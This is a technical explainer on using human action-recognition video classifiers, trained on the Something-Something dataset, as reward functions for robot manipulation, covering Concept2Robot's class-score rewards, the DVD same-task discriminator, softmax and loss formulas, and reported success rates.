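# Human action-recognition classifiers as reward functions for robots

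## Rewards, video classifiers and the human videos they learn from

A reward function scores a robot's behaviour, and the robot learns to maximise that score. Engineers have mostly written reward functions by hand, one per task. An alternative is to use an action classifier, a neural network trained on videos of people to name the action in a short clip. For example, given a clip of a robot pushing at a drawer, the probability the network assigns to "closing something" becomes the reward. A single network could supply rewards for many tasks this way, without a handwritten formula for each.

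### A reward for closing a drawer

Take a robot arm in front of an open drawer. In a simulator the program holds the exact position of every object, and the reward can be short. *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a two-part formula for its simulated drawer tasks. Write h for the position of the gripper, p for that of the drawer and g for the place where the drawer should end up. The reward is then

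$$R = -\lVert h-p\rVert \;+\; \mathbb{1}\big[\lVert h-p\rVert < 0.08\big]\cdot 1000\cdot \exp\!\big(-\lVert p-g\rVert^2/0.01\big)$$

The left-hand term rewards the robot for moving the gripper towards the drawer, since it rises to zero as the distance between them shrinks. The rest applies only when the gripper is within 0.08 of the drawer (in the simulator's units of length), and it grows as the drawer nears its goal. With the gripper in place, the reward is about 18 when the drawer is 0.2 short of shut, about 368 when it is 0.1 short, and 1,000 when it is shut. The paper omits the minus sign from the exponent, which is almost certainly a misprint, because the formula as printed would reward the robot for keeping the drawer as far from shut as possible.

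A reward that uses exact positions can also be poor. Those drawer tasks build on *Meta-World* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks. Its designers initially wrote a single reward for one pick-and-place task, then trimmed it to fit the others. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revision of the benchmark, reports that on some tasks, optimising that reward never produced a policy with a high success rate.

Every formula of this kind needs p, the position of the drawer, but a robot in a real kitchen has only a camera, which records a grid of colour values and does not measure the drawer's position. Engineers can add a sensor. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, put a motion sensor in a door handle to get a reference reward for door opening. This is reasonable for one laboratory door but impractical for every drawer a household robot might meet. A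 blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a similar problem with cabinets, where the formula has to balance reaching for the handle, grasping it and gradually opening the door, for cabinets of different shapes.

Rewarding a robot for making its camera image match a photograph of the closed drawer, pixel by pixel, tends to fail because the arm and its shadow take up far more of the picture than a small object does. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) reports that the robot usually moves its arm to where the arm was in the photograph and ignores the object.

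### Trying and planning

A policy is the rule by which a robot chooses its actions from what it observes. In reinforcement learning the robot tries something, the reward function scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Then the cycle repeats. What the algorithm pushes up is usually a discounted sum of rewards over time,

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

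where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes early reward worth more than late reward.

The number of attempts needed varies widely. *Teaching Robots to Understand Semantic Concepts* (Levine and Sermanet, 2017) reports that Sermanet's door-opening arm succeeded every time after 11 rounds of ten attempts each. It had a head start, because a person had first guided it through a motion that opened the door about one time in ten. In *Perceptual Reward Functions*, Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi (2016) ran 60,000 episodes of the video game Breakout to train one agent from scratch. A simulator can run that many episodes overnight but a physical arm cannot, which is one reason roboticists often prefer to plan.

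A planning robot uses the reward function to choose actions rather than to train a policy. It predicts the results of different courses of action with a model of the world, scores the predictions with the reward function and carries out a course that scores well. In visual planning, the predictions are video. Ebert and colleagues had robots push objects around unattended with random actions, then trained a network on the recordings to predict the frames that would follow from the current image and a sequence of actions. To perform a task, the planner scored many of these predictions, executed only the first action of the best sequence, took a new image and planned again. The same video model can be used for any task, because only the reward changes between tasks. However, the reward function scores predicted frames, so any blur or error in the prediction affects the score.

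The planner still has to search a very large space of action sequences, and the usual tool is the cross-entropy method. It began, as *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) recounts, as a way of estimating the probabilities of rare events. For a robot it goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of random action sequences, say 100, from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with its own mean and spread for each action in the sequence).
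2. Predict the outcome of each sequence and score it with the reward function.
3. Keep the best few, say 10. These are the elite set.
4. Reset the mean and spread of the distribution to those of the elite set, and draw again.

After a few rounds, the samples cluster in a high-scoring region. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) gives the figures of 10 and 100 as an example, and notes that the planner may return either the best sample of the last round or the mean of the final distribution.

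The method needs only a number from the reward for each candidate, not derivatives, so a large video network can replace a formula without any change to the search. It is also inefficient. Each round runs the video model and the reward once per sample, and *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) objects that blind sampling ignores the gradients that a learned model could provide to guide the search. Ebert and colleagues defend sampling because it makes it easy to discard actions outside the range the video model was trained on, where its predictions would be unreliable.

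Reinforcement learning and planning are both vulnerable to errors in the reward, because they find whatever scores highest, whether or not the drawer has closed. If the reward overrates a gripper that hovers in front of the drawer, a more thorough search will find hovering that scores even higher.

### What an action classifier computes

An action classifier takes a video clip, as a stack of images, and assigns a probability to each action on a fixed list. *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning* (Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues, 2018) used clips of 48 frames at 12 frames per second, or four seconds of video, and cropped each frame to 96 by 96 pixels.

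Their network uses 3D convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the input and computes a weighted sum at every position. In a 3D convolution, the filter covers three pixels by three pixels by three frames, and it slides through time as well as across the image. It can respond strongly to an edge that moves to the left and weakly to the same edge at rest, which no filter confined to one frame can do. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Many newer classifiers instead use a transformer, which cuts the frames into patches and updates each patch using information from the others, including those in earlier and later frames. The network computes how much weight to give each patch from the patches' content.

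Either design boils the clip down to a list of numbers, and a last layer turns that list into one raw score per action, the logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit for action k and the list holds K actions, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the list had only three actions, "closing something", "pushing something" and "holding something", with logits of 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. During training, the network processes clips with known labels, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This quantity is called the cross-entropy loss, which is different from the cross-entropy search method.

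The probability that the classifier assigns to a named action is that action's class score, which can serve as a reward. Unlike the drawer formula, a class score depends on the other labels in the list, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A clip of a robot doing nothing still receives a full set of probabilities, and "closing something" may score high only because the other labels fit even worse.

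### Something-Something

The actions a classifier can recognise depend on the clips it learned from. For robot rewards, these have very often come from Something-Something, a dataset of short clips of people handling objects. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, describe how their company, Twenty Billion Neurons, made it. They started with the labels, whereas most video datasets start with footage from the internet and add labels afterwards. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, picked a template such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", acted it out with objects they chose, uploaded the video and typed the objects' names into the blanks. Software checked each video's length and whether it was a duplicate, and a human operator then checked that it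 showed the right thing.

The first release holds 108,499 clips from 1,133 workers. The clips last between two and six seconds, 4.03 on average, and fall into 174 classes, one per template. The classes are uneven in size, with 986 clips for "Holding [something]" and 77 for "Poking a hole into [some substance]". Each worker's clips appear in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a classifier's test result reflects how well it handles people who are not in its training data.

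Mahdisoltani and colleagues used the second release, which has 220,847 clips of the same 174 classes. Qualcomm's *Something-Something v2 dataset* page gives the same total, split into 168,913 clips for training, 24,777 for validation and 27,157 for testing. Some robotics papers, including *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021), give the total as 220,837, but the three parts add up to 220,847.

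The template leaves the object blank because actions and objects combine in far too many ways for anyone to film them all, and many of the combinations are absurd (one of the makers' examples is moving an elephant on the table). Letting the workers choose the objects yields combinations that occur in ordinary life. The blank also puts very different scenes under one label. Opening a door looks quite unlike opening a zipper or a mouth, and Goyal and colleagues argue that the concept of opening consists in what these cases share. A network trained to give them all the same label has to learn more than how to recognise doors, which makes the training well suited to a robot that may face an unfamiliar drawer.

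The classifier also cannot rely on recognising scenery. In many older datasets, a single frame was enough to identify the action, since a green field meant football. Mahdisoltani and colleagues tested whether this was true of the second release. A standard image network that saw only the middle frame named the right action about 13% of the time, against less than 1% for blind guessing. Averaging its output over all 48 frames raised this to no more than 18%. Adding a network that read the frames in order raised accuracy to 32%, and the best model with 3D convolutions reached 51%. Part of the gain from 32% to 51% may come from training the whole network on this dataset, whereas the image network had learned its features from photographs. The rise from 18% to 32% is clearer evidence that motion matters, because the frames and the image network were the same and the main addition was the order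 of the frames. Later classifiers are much more accurate than these 2018 models, but that conclusion does not depend on the exact accuracies.

The makers also built in contrasts by grouping similar templates and encouraging workers to film several from one group with the same object. One group consists of "Opening [something]", "Closing [something]", and pretending to do either. In all four cases a hand moves towards a drawer, for example, and a viewer can tell which label is correct only by looking at the drawer. Such classes should be useful for a reward, because a robot that makes a closing motion but leaves the drawer open looks more like someone pretending to close it than someone closing it.

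A classifier can have a label on its list without having learned the distinction, though. Goyal and colleagues report that a 3D convolutional network misclassified 88.5% of clips across all 174 classes in their first experiments, and that standard networks could hardly tell many of the subtle classes apart.

### The bet on human video

A network that can recognize "closing something" in clips of more than a thousand people, with different hands, rooms and objects, may also recognize it when a gripper does the closing. Every method that takes robot rewards from human video assumes some form of this generalization. Concept2Robot uses the class score itself as the reward, while DVD, the same-task discriminator of Chen and colleagues, compares the robot's clip with a human one. Human clips are attractive because they already exist, whereas recording robots at scale takes supervision, safety measures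 and someone to put the objects back after each attempt.

The variety of the clips is the best reason to expect a classifier trained on them to work on robots. When the hand, the object and the background all change from clip to clip, the movement of the object is the most reliable cue for a network. But the hand is nearly always human. Training does not penalise a network for treating skin and fingers as part of the evidence for "closing", and a metal gripper has neither. Chen and colleagues count differences in body and in the look of the scene among the main obstacles to using such video. These differences make up the visual domain gap.

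The idea comes from earlier work on perceptual rewards, in which Edwards and colleagues rewarded an agent according to how closely its camera or screen image resembled a picture or video of the goal. Sermanet and colleagues then learned a door-opening reward from videos containing only people, and found that it rose to its maximum when a robot arm opened the door. The viewpoint was fixed, and although they filmed both door opening and pouring, they tried only door opening on a real robot.

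## Rewarding a robot with the classifier's score for a named action

In *Concept2Robot*, Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues (2020) increased the number of tasks from one to 78. They trained a simulated arm using the class scores of a classifier trained on Something-Something, without writing a reward by hand for any of the tasks. They published the work as a journal article under the same title in 2021.

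### One episode, from label to reward

Singh and Liao, in *Concept2Robot 2.0*, describe the mechanics closely. Theirs is a 2021 student report from the University of Texas at Austin, and it builds on the code that Shao and colleagues released. A training episode goes like this:

1. An engineer picks a label from the classifier's list, such as "putting something behind something", and sets up a simulated table with suitable objects.
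2. A camera takes one colour image of the table, 120 by 160 pixels. The policy receives this image and the instruction.
3. The policy outputs a complete motion for the arm and gripper.
4. The arm executes the motion from start to finish without consulting the camera again. Roboticists call this open-loop execution.
5. The simulator renders the episode as a video of up to 49 frames.
6. The classifier processes the video, and the class score for the chosen label is the reward.

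The arm is a simulated Franka Panda, a common research model, with a two-fingered gripper. Inside the policy, an image network (ResNet-18) reduces the picture to 256 numbers and a language model (BERT) reduces the instruction to 128. Further layers compute the motion from both sets of numbers. The instruction is the same in every episode while the robot practises a single task, so it is useful only when one policy has to perform many tasks.

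This loop does not require the position of any object. The engineer still has to build a scene in which the action is possible, but can define the reward for a new task just by choosing a different label.

### How the policy describes a motion

The policy does not choose a position for every joint at every moment. It fills in the blanks of an equation that generates the motion:

$$\ddot{y}(t) = k_p\,\big(g - y(t)\big) - k_d\,\dot{y}(t) + f(t)$$

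Here y is the state of the gripper, given by seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the fingers are open. One dot means velocity and two dots mean acceleration. The goal pose g is where the gripper should end up.

The term $k_p(g-y)$ acts like a spring stretched between the gripper and the goal, pulling harder the further away the gripper is. The term $-k_d\,\dot{y}$ acts like a damper, opposing the velocity to keep the gripper from swinging past the goal and back. The constants $k_p$ and $k_d$ set their strengths. The last term, $f(t)$, is an extra push that the policy can set separately for each timestep.

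Suppose $k_p$ is 25, $k_d$ is 10, the goal is 30 centimetres away and f is zero. A gripper that starts at rest moves about 21 centimetres in the first half second and 29 in the first full second, then settles at the goal without overshooting. If the constants are the same in every direction, it moves in a straight line, which is enough to push a box across a table. To lift a box over a bottle and set it down on the far side, the gripper has to follow a curve, and the forces f(t) can bend its path.

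Shao and colleagues trained two kinds of policy. One outputs only the goal pose, which is seven numbers. The other also outputs forces for 49 timesteps, which brings the total to 350. Even before training, both kinds move the arm towards a definite place. This probably helps early on, since an arm that twitched at random would rarely produce a clip that resembles any action.

### One decision, one reward

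In each episode the policy receives one image, commits to one motion and receives one reward. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, a term that comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In a bandit problem, a gambler has to learn which of several machines pays best. In the contextual version, the gambler gets some information before each pull, as the robot gets an image before each motion. The simulator resets the table after every episode, so a motion has no effect on later episodes. The discounted sum of rewards therefore has only one term, and the discount factor γ has no effect.

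Two networks do the learning. The critic, written Q(s, a), estimates the reward that motion a will earn in scene s. The program stores the scene, the motion and the class score r of each episode, and trains the critic on samples from this store to reduce the squared error

$$L_c = \big(r - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

The critic's training target is always a class score that the classifier has computed, so training the critic is plain regression. This is the main convenience of the bandit formulation. In a task with many decisions, the target would also include the critic's own estimate of future rewards, so an error in one estimate could spread to others.

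The actor is the policy itself, and its loss is

$$L_a = -Q\big(s, \mathrm{Actor}(s)\big)$$

To reduce this loss, the algorithm adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate for the actor's motion, while keeping the critic's weights fixed. The critic is useful because the class score depends on a video that a simulator renders from the motion. The learner has no simple way to calculate how a small shift in the goal pose would change that video, but it can easily calculate how the shift would change the critic's estimate. This pairing of actor and critic is an existing algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG).

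Shao and colleagues also used the cross-entropy method, which starts from the motion the actor proposes, samples variations on it, scores them with the critic and moves towards the highest-scoring ones. Scoring a sample this way takes one pass through the critic, instead of running a video model and computing the reward. Only the final motion has to go through the simulator and the classifier.

The robot learns from a critic that estimates the class score, which is itself only a proxy for success. Training usually corrects the critic's errors. If the critic overrates a motion, the search finds that motion, the arm executes it, and the true class score goes into the store. The classifier's errors remain uncorrected because no step of training checks whether the task was done.

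Treating a motion as one decision also has drawbacks. A single number is the only feedback on as many as 350 choices, and it doesn't show which of them helped. The finished policy also cannot react to what happens during the motion, so if the box slips from the gripper halfway, the arm completes the motion without it.

### Three candidate motions

Suppose the robot is learning "putting something behind something" with a box and a bottle, and the classifier has just three labels. The critic has little data so far, and the robot tries three motions. The logits are invented.

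| Motion | Logit, "putting behind" | Logit, "putting next to" | Logit, "pushing left to right" | Class score, "putting behind" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sets the box down beside the bottle | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| B: sets the box down behind the bottle | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| C: slides the box past the bottle | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.11 |

The softmax of each row's logits gives the class score in the last column. The critic learns to predict 0.37, 0.74 and 0.11 for the three motions, and the actor's next proposals shift towards B.

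Motion A has the highest logit for "putting behind", since a gripper lowering a box near a bottle is strong evidence for any kind of putting. In motion B the bottle hides part of the box, so all three logits are lower. B still has the highest softmax probability for "putting behind", because the softmax scores each label relative to the others and "next to" fits A even better than "behind" does. With the raw logit as the reward, the robot would have learned to put the box beside the bottle.

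The competition between labels is therefore useful when the list contains the likely mistakes, but it doesn't help with a mistake that has no label. If the arm knocks the bottle over on the way and no label describes that, "putting behind" may still score high.

### From single-task policies to one

After this stage Shao and colleagues had a separate policy for each task. In the second stage they trained a single multi-task policy to imitate all of them, using supervised learning. Each single-task policy supplied examples of a scene, an instruction and the motion to perform, and the multi-task network learned to output the same motion from the same scene and instruction. The multi-task policy needs the instruction to determine which task to perform, because the same box and bottle might be used in tasks for "behind", "in front of" or "next to".

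Splitting the training into two stages makes sense because reinforcement learning is slow and can fail on a given task, and training each task separately keeps one failure from disturbing the rest. But the second stage doesn't use the class score directly, so the multi-task policy can inherit a teacher's faults. If a teacher has learned a motion that scores highly without being the named action, the multi-task policy will learn it too, unless someone removes that teacher first.

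Shao and colleagues also show cases in which the multi-task policy generalizes to new instructions that resemble the old ones. The reward is still limited to the classifier's list of actions, so an instruction with no matching label has no class score for training a new teacher.

### Results from 2020 and later reruns

Because the class score is the reward, it cannot also be used to judge whether the method worked, so Shao and colleagues wrote a success measure for each task by hand. For "putting something behind something", the measure checks whether the robot moved the grasped object behind a stationary one. Such a check is easier to write than a reward because it only has to give a yes or no, without guiding the robot towards success. It still took human work for each task, and it relies on object positions from the simulator.

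Shao and colleagues report that, by these measures, the multi-task policy learned to perform "a large percentage" of its 78 tasks. They describe the tasks as more varied and complex than any in earlier robot manipulation work. These results date from 2020 and come from simulation, so the classifier scored computer-generated videos.

Singh and Liao quote the original success rates for four single-task policies, each averaged over 100 episodes, alongside their own results. They kept the reward and replaced the part of the policy that processes the image. They tried ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family as the original, and VirTex, a ResNet-50 first trained to caption photographs. They also tried CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with text, which replaced the language model too. The table gives success rates in percent. All of Singh and Liao's policies in the table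 output forces as well as a goal pose.

| Task | Original, goal pose only | Original, with forces | ResNet-50 | VirTex | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving something closer to something | 87 | 88 | 49 | 64 | 74.8 |
| Putting something behind something | 43 | 51 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| Pushing something from left to right | 92 | 95 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 99.8 |
| Pulling something from left to right | 89 | 88 | 100 | 80.4 | 99 |

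The original policies usually trained for 100,000 episodes each, which took weeks. The students could train each of theirs for only 10,000, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and the first 1,000 episodes were random motions. Their policies still beat the original success rates on three of the four tasks with CLIP and with ResNet-50. Policies using CLIP needed about 3,000 episodes to reach success rates that took 6,000 or 7,000 with the other networks.

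"Moving something closer to something" is the exception, possibly because training was short. Choosing only the goal pose means the policy has to learn seven numbers instead of 350, which is easier with few episodes. When the students limited the policy to the goal pose for that task, the success rate rose from 49% to 62.8% with ResNet-50 and from 64% to 67.6% with VirTex.

Singh and Liao tested their policies on the success measure after every 1,000 episodes of training and kept the version that did best. The robot never trained on the success measure, but using it to choose a version may account for part of the policies' advantage in the comparison, because a policy that goes on maximising the class score can get worse at the task itself. This way of choosing also depends on the simulator. Anyone who used a class score because they had no success measure would have to choose a version another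 way.

A more recent rerun roughly confirms the higher rates. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adapt2Reward*, trained policies on the class score as a baseline for their own reward. Their figures imply success rates of 91% for pushing a box from left to right and 90% for moving a box closer to another in the original scene, both within a few points of the 2020 rates. Success fell when they changed the camera angle or added objects. Yang and colleagues hoped to beat this method and had no reason to overstate its success, which gives the agreement some weight.

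They also trained policies for 68 tasks with hand-written rewards. Their own reward, which scores a clip against a written instruction, matched or exceeded the hand-written one on most tasks. They suggest that their reward gives partial credit to near misses, whereas the hand-written reward was binary. A class score is also graded, which helps a learner that has not yet succeeded. But a binary reward is a weak baseline. To show that a learned score works as well as a carefully engineered reward, one would have to compare it with a graded formula, such as the hand-written one for the drawer in the previous section.

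On several tasks, notably dropping a box onto a book and pushing a box off a book, the class score did clearly worse than the reward of Yang and colleagues. They blame the blanks in the templates. A classifier trained on "dropping something onto something" never had to learn which object was which, so it might score a book dropped onto a box just as highly. If so, the blanks would hurt the classifier on tasks where the identity of the objects matters, even though they help it handle an unfamiliar drawer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the blanks, because Yang and colleagues also started from a larger model that had learned from 17 million human images and videos with text. They then trained it further on successful and failed robot attempts at 12 of the tasks.

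### Why "behind" is hard

In the original results, "putting something behind something" succeeds about half as often as the other three tasks, probably in part because of the camera's viewpoint. An object pushed from left to right crosses the picture, and many pixels change in a consistent direction. An object pushed behind a bottle moves away from the camera, so it shifts only a little in the image and shrinks slightly. The bottle then hides at least part of the object just as the task succeeds, obscuring the best evidence the classifier could have.

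The task also resembles "putting something next to something" and "putting something in front of something", which have separate labels but whose clips look much the same until the last moment. "Moving something closer to something" also involves two objects, but the robot can approach from any side and stop at many distances. For "behind", the acceptable region is small and lies on the far side of an obstacle.

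That obstacle makes both the recognition and the motion harder. A straight path to the far side may run through the bottle, so forces ought to help here. In the original results, the success rate was 43% without forces and 51% with them. With 100 test episodes each, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The low rate may come from poor classifier scores or from the policy failing to find motions that score well. In the student results, Singh and Liao changed only the policy's side and reached 63.2%, so the reward could support at least that rate and did not impose the original 43% as a limit. Checking the class scores of the remaining failures would help identify their cause. Those with high scores would be false positives, which a better policy would only produce more of, while low scores would mean that the reward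 was right and the policy still had something to learn.

### Choosing the form of the score

Concept2Robot uses the classifier's probability for the named action as the reward. It computes this probability on the whole clip and gives the reward once, at the end. Each of these three choices has an alternative.

An engineer could use the logarithm of the probability instead. This doesn't affect a planner that picks the best of several known clips, because the logarithm preserves their order, but it does affect learning. With 174 labels, blind guessing gives each label a probability of about 0.006, so nearly every score is close to zero early in training. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to a probability reward and will barely change the critic's squared error. The same rise adds 2.3 to a log-probability reward, compared with about 0.6 for a rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

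The logarithm also penalises unreliable motions. Suppose one motion scores 0.9 half the time and 0.001 the other half, while another always scores 0.2. The erratic motion has the higher average probability, 0.45 to 0.2, but the consistent one has the higher average log-probability, −1.6 to −3.5. If success means finishing the task as often as possible, the erratic motion is probably the better choice, and the plain probability is the better reward. The logarithm is more attractive early in training, when the robot needs some signal to follow. An engineer could also set a minimum value for the logarithm so that one very low score does not dominate the average.

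Scoring the whole clip suits a classifier trained on Something-Something, whose clips each show one action from beginning to end. An episode of 49 frames is also close to the 48 frames that Mahdisoltani and colleagues used. For a longer episode, an engineer might slide a window of that length along the video and score each window. But a window that starts after the drawer has shut shows a motionless gripper in front of a closed drawer, and a classifier might reasonably label it "holding something". Taking the highest score of any window avoids this problem, but a robot that closes the drawer and then pulls it open again would keep the full reward.

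A reward at every step would tell the robot which part of the motion helped, and would suit a policy that watches the scene as it acts. The obvious method is to score the video so far at each step and add up the scores. Then the robot gains by reaching a high-scoring moment early and staying there, whether or not it finishes. Paying only for the change in the score avoids this. If $p_t$ is the class score of the video up to step t, the payments add up to

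$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - p_{t-1}) = p_T - p_0$$

which is the final score minus a starting value that the robot cannot influence. (This holds exactly when γ is 1.) The total reward is the same as with a single score at the end, but it arrives in instalments.

Per-frame rewards are only as good as the classifier's scores for unfinished clips, and a classifier trained on finished actions has had few such clips to learn from. Half a second into an episode, "pushing", "moving" and "putting" may all look the same. Scoring every frame also takes 4.9 million runs of the classifier over 100,000 episodes, compared with 100,000 runs for one score per episode. For short tasks and an open-loop policy, a single score at the end is the sensible choice.

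### Using recognition to choose the skill

A classifier can also help a robot without supplying a reward. In *Human-to-Robot Interaction*, Canh, Tran and colleagues (2026) use action recognition to identify what a person in a video is doing, then have the robot do the same thing with a skill it learned separately. A network based on ResNet-50 assigns the video to one of ten manipulation actions, and a vision-language model names the objects. Together they produce a short command such as "place apple on plate".

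The skills come from reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward of three positive terms and six penalties. After the robot makes contact with the object, for example, it earns

$$r = w_3\,e^{-\lVert p_o-p_g\rVert/\lambda_3} + w_4\,e^{-\lVert p_o-p_g\rVert/\lambda_4}$$

where $p_o$ is the position of the object, $p_g$ is the position of the goal, and the weights $w_3$ and $w_4$ are 2 and 3. Because $\lambda_3$ is much larger than $\lambda_4$, the left-hand term falls off slowly with distance and draws the object in from across the table, while the other becomes large only near the goal and rewards precision. The penalties cover such things as collisions, jerky movement and leaving the workspace. Unlike a Concept2Robot policy, this one chooses joint velocities at every step and can correct itself on the way.

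Canh and colleagues report that the network named the action correctly in 89.97% of cases and that the robot succeeded in 87.5% of its attempts, averaged over reaching, picking, moving and putting. They tested the system in simulation and on a real arm. If recognition and execution fail independently, the robot would complete the correct action about 79% of the time, not counting mistakes about the objects.

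In this arrangement the classifier processes only videos of people, like those it was trained on, and never has to classify footage of a metal gripper. Mistakes also do less damage. If the network confuses "pick" with "move", the robot performs the wrong skill once, whereas a robot rewarded with the class score can learn the wrong behaviour.

The method of Canh and colleagues requires some of the manual work that Concept2Robot was meant to remove. Its reward uses the positions of the object and the goal, along with weights, distance scales and penalties that someone has to tune. The robot can also act on a recognised action only if it already has the skill. Canh and colleagues tested four skills, whereas Shao and colleagues used class scores to train 78 tasks.

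## Rewarding a robot for doing the same task as a human clip

A class score can only reward actions on the classifier's list. To reward any other action, an engineer has to add a label, collect clips for it and retrain the classifier. Chen and colleagues' Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD) uses a human clip instead of a label. Someone films the task once or picks an existing clip, and the reward is DVD's estimate of the probability that the robot clip shows the same task.

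This reward is R(h, v), where h is the human clip and v is the robot clip. With the same network weights, the robot earns reward for closing things if h shows a person closing a drawer, and for pushing things to the right if h shows a person pushing a cup to the right.

### What counts as the same task

DVD still relies on a list of labels, but only during training. Two clips count as the same task if they have the same Something-Something label. The labels don't name the object, so a clip of someone closing a box matches a clip of someone closing a drawer. Chen and colleagues used human clips from up to 15 of the dataset's 174 classes.

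The human clip is therefore a fairly loose instruction. The simulated table in Chen and colleagues' published code has a drawer, a faucet, a mug and a coffee machine on it. One of their tasks is to move the faucet to the right, and the corresponding human label covers anything that moves from left to right. So the training labels don't teach DVD to score a robot that turns the faucet higher than one that pushes the mug the same way, although the objects in the human clip might still affect the score.

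DVD also learns from robot clips, though from far fewer of them than human clips. The example training command in the code uses human clips of six tasks and 180 robot clips, 60 for each of three tasks. The three tasks are closing something, moving something away from the camera and moving something from left to right. A planner produced the robot clips that come with the code using the simulator's true reward, so they still depend on a hand-written reward. Chen and colleagues call these clips "very imperfect" and advise anyone who needs better ones to script the arm's path by hand.

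### A frozen encoder and a small comparison network

DVD uses a video encoder to turn each clip into a list of numbers, called its encoding. A small fully connected network then takes the encodings of two clips and outputs the probability that the clips show the same task.

Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on all of Something-Something and then froze its weights, so only the comparison network learns from the pairs of clips. The Stanford AI Lab's blog post on this work, *Reward Isn't Free*, describes the whole classifier as trained "from scratch", but the paper and the code both use the pretrained encoder.

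Freezing the encoder makes sense with so little robot video. An encoder with millions of adjustable weights could memorise 180 robot clips and lose some of what it had learned from more than 200,000 human ones. Training only a small network on top reduces this risk. It also takes little compute, because each clip's encoding never changes and can be reused.

However, the comparison network can only use information that the encoding retains. The encoder was trained to tell human actions apart and never had to process a gripper. If it gives nearly the same encoding to a robot closing a drawer and a robot opening one, no comparison network can separate them reliably. *AtomEgo* (2026) measures a similar weakness in newer models that learn from first-person human video and robot video together. On seven sets of clips of people and robots doing matching tasks, one model gave the highest similarity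 both to human and robot clips of the same task and to clips of different tasks. A reward built on such encodings would be high for the right behaviour and for much of the wrong behaviour.

The pretraining also means that the tasks Chen and colleagues held out to test DVD were only partly new to it. These tasks were absent from the comparison network's training pairs and from the robot data, but the encoder had already learned from labelled human clips of every action in Something-Something.

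### Learning from triplets

DVD trains on triplets of clips. The anchor c can show any of the training tasks, the clip c⁺ shows the same task as the anchor, and the clip c⁻ shows a different one. The loss for one triplet is

$$L = -\log R(c, c^{+}) - \log\big(1 - R(c, c^{-})\big)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss again, now with two possible answers, "same" and "different". The first term is small when the matching pair has a score near 1, and the second is small when the non-matching pair has a score near 0.

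Suppose the anchor shows a person closing a drawer, c⁺ shows a robot closing one, and c⁻ shows a person pushing a cup to the right. If the network gives the matching pair a score of 0.8 and the non-matching pair 0.3, the loss is −log 0.8 − log 0.7, or about 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58. A network that gave every pair 0.5 would have a loss of 1.39. If training improves the scores to 0.95 and 0.05, the loss falls to 0.10.

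Chen and colleagues print this expression without the minus signs and state that training minimises it, which must be a slip. Without the minus signs, the scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give −0.58, and swapping them gives −2.81, which is lower. Minimising the printed formula would therefore reward the robot for doing anything except the task in the human clip. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with Chen and colleagues' paper, contains the same slip. The printed formula is correct if training maximises it, as Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) do in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for a network that tells real images from generated ones.

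Contrastive learning methods also use matching and non-matching examples. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains that they move the encodings of matching items closer together and push the others apart. DVD cannot move its encodings because its encoder is frozen, so it learns a rule for comparing them.

The example command trains on clips of random length, between 20 and 40 frames. This probably helps keep the network from using a clip's length as a clue to its task or source.

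### What an ideal discriminator would output

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the score would have a simple form. Take a particular pair of clips, and let m be the density of that pair among the matching pairs in training, which is roughly how often it turns up there. Let n be its density among the non-matching pairs. Each triplet supplies one pair of each kind, so the two kinds are equally common. If the network gives this pair the score s, the pair contributes

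$$-m\log s - n\log(1-s)$$

to the expected loss. The derivative with respect to s is −m/s + n/(1−s), and setting it to zero gives

$$s^{*} = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

This is the minimum, because the expression curves upwards everywhere between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues prove the same result for their discriminator. A pair that is four times as common among the matches as among the non-matches should score 4/(4+1), or 0.8.

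*Neural Methods for Point-wise Dependency Estimation* (Tsai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses this result to estimate how strongly two items go together, and corrects for unequal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. With k non-matching pairs for every matching one, the ideal score becomes m/(m + kn). If Chen and colleagues had drawn three different-task clips for each anchor instead of one, the score of 0.8 would have been 4/7, about 0.57, for the same pair of clips.

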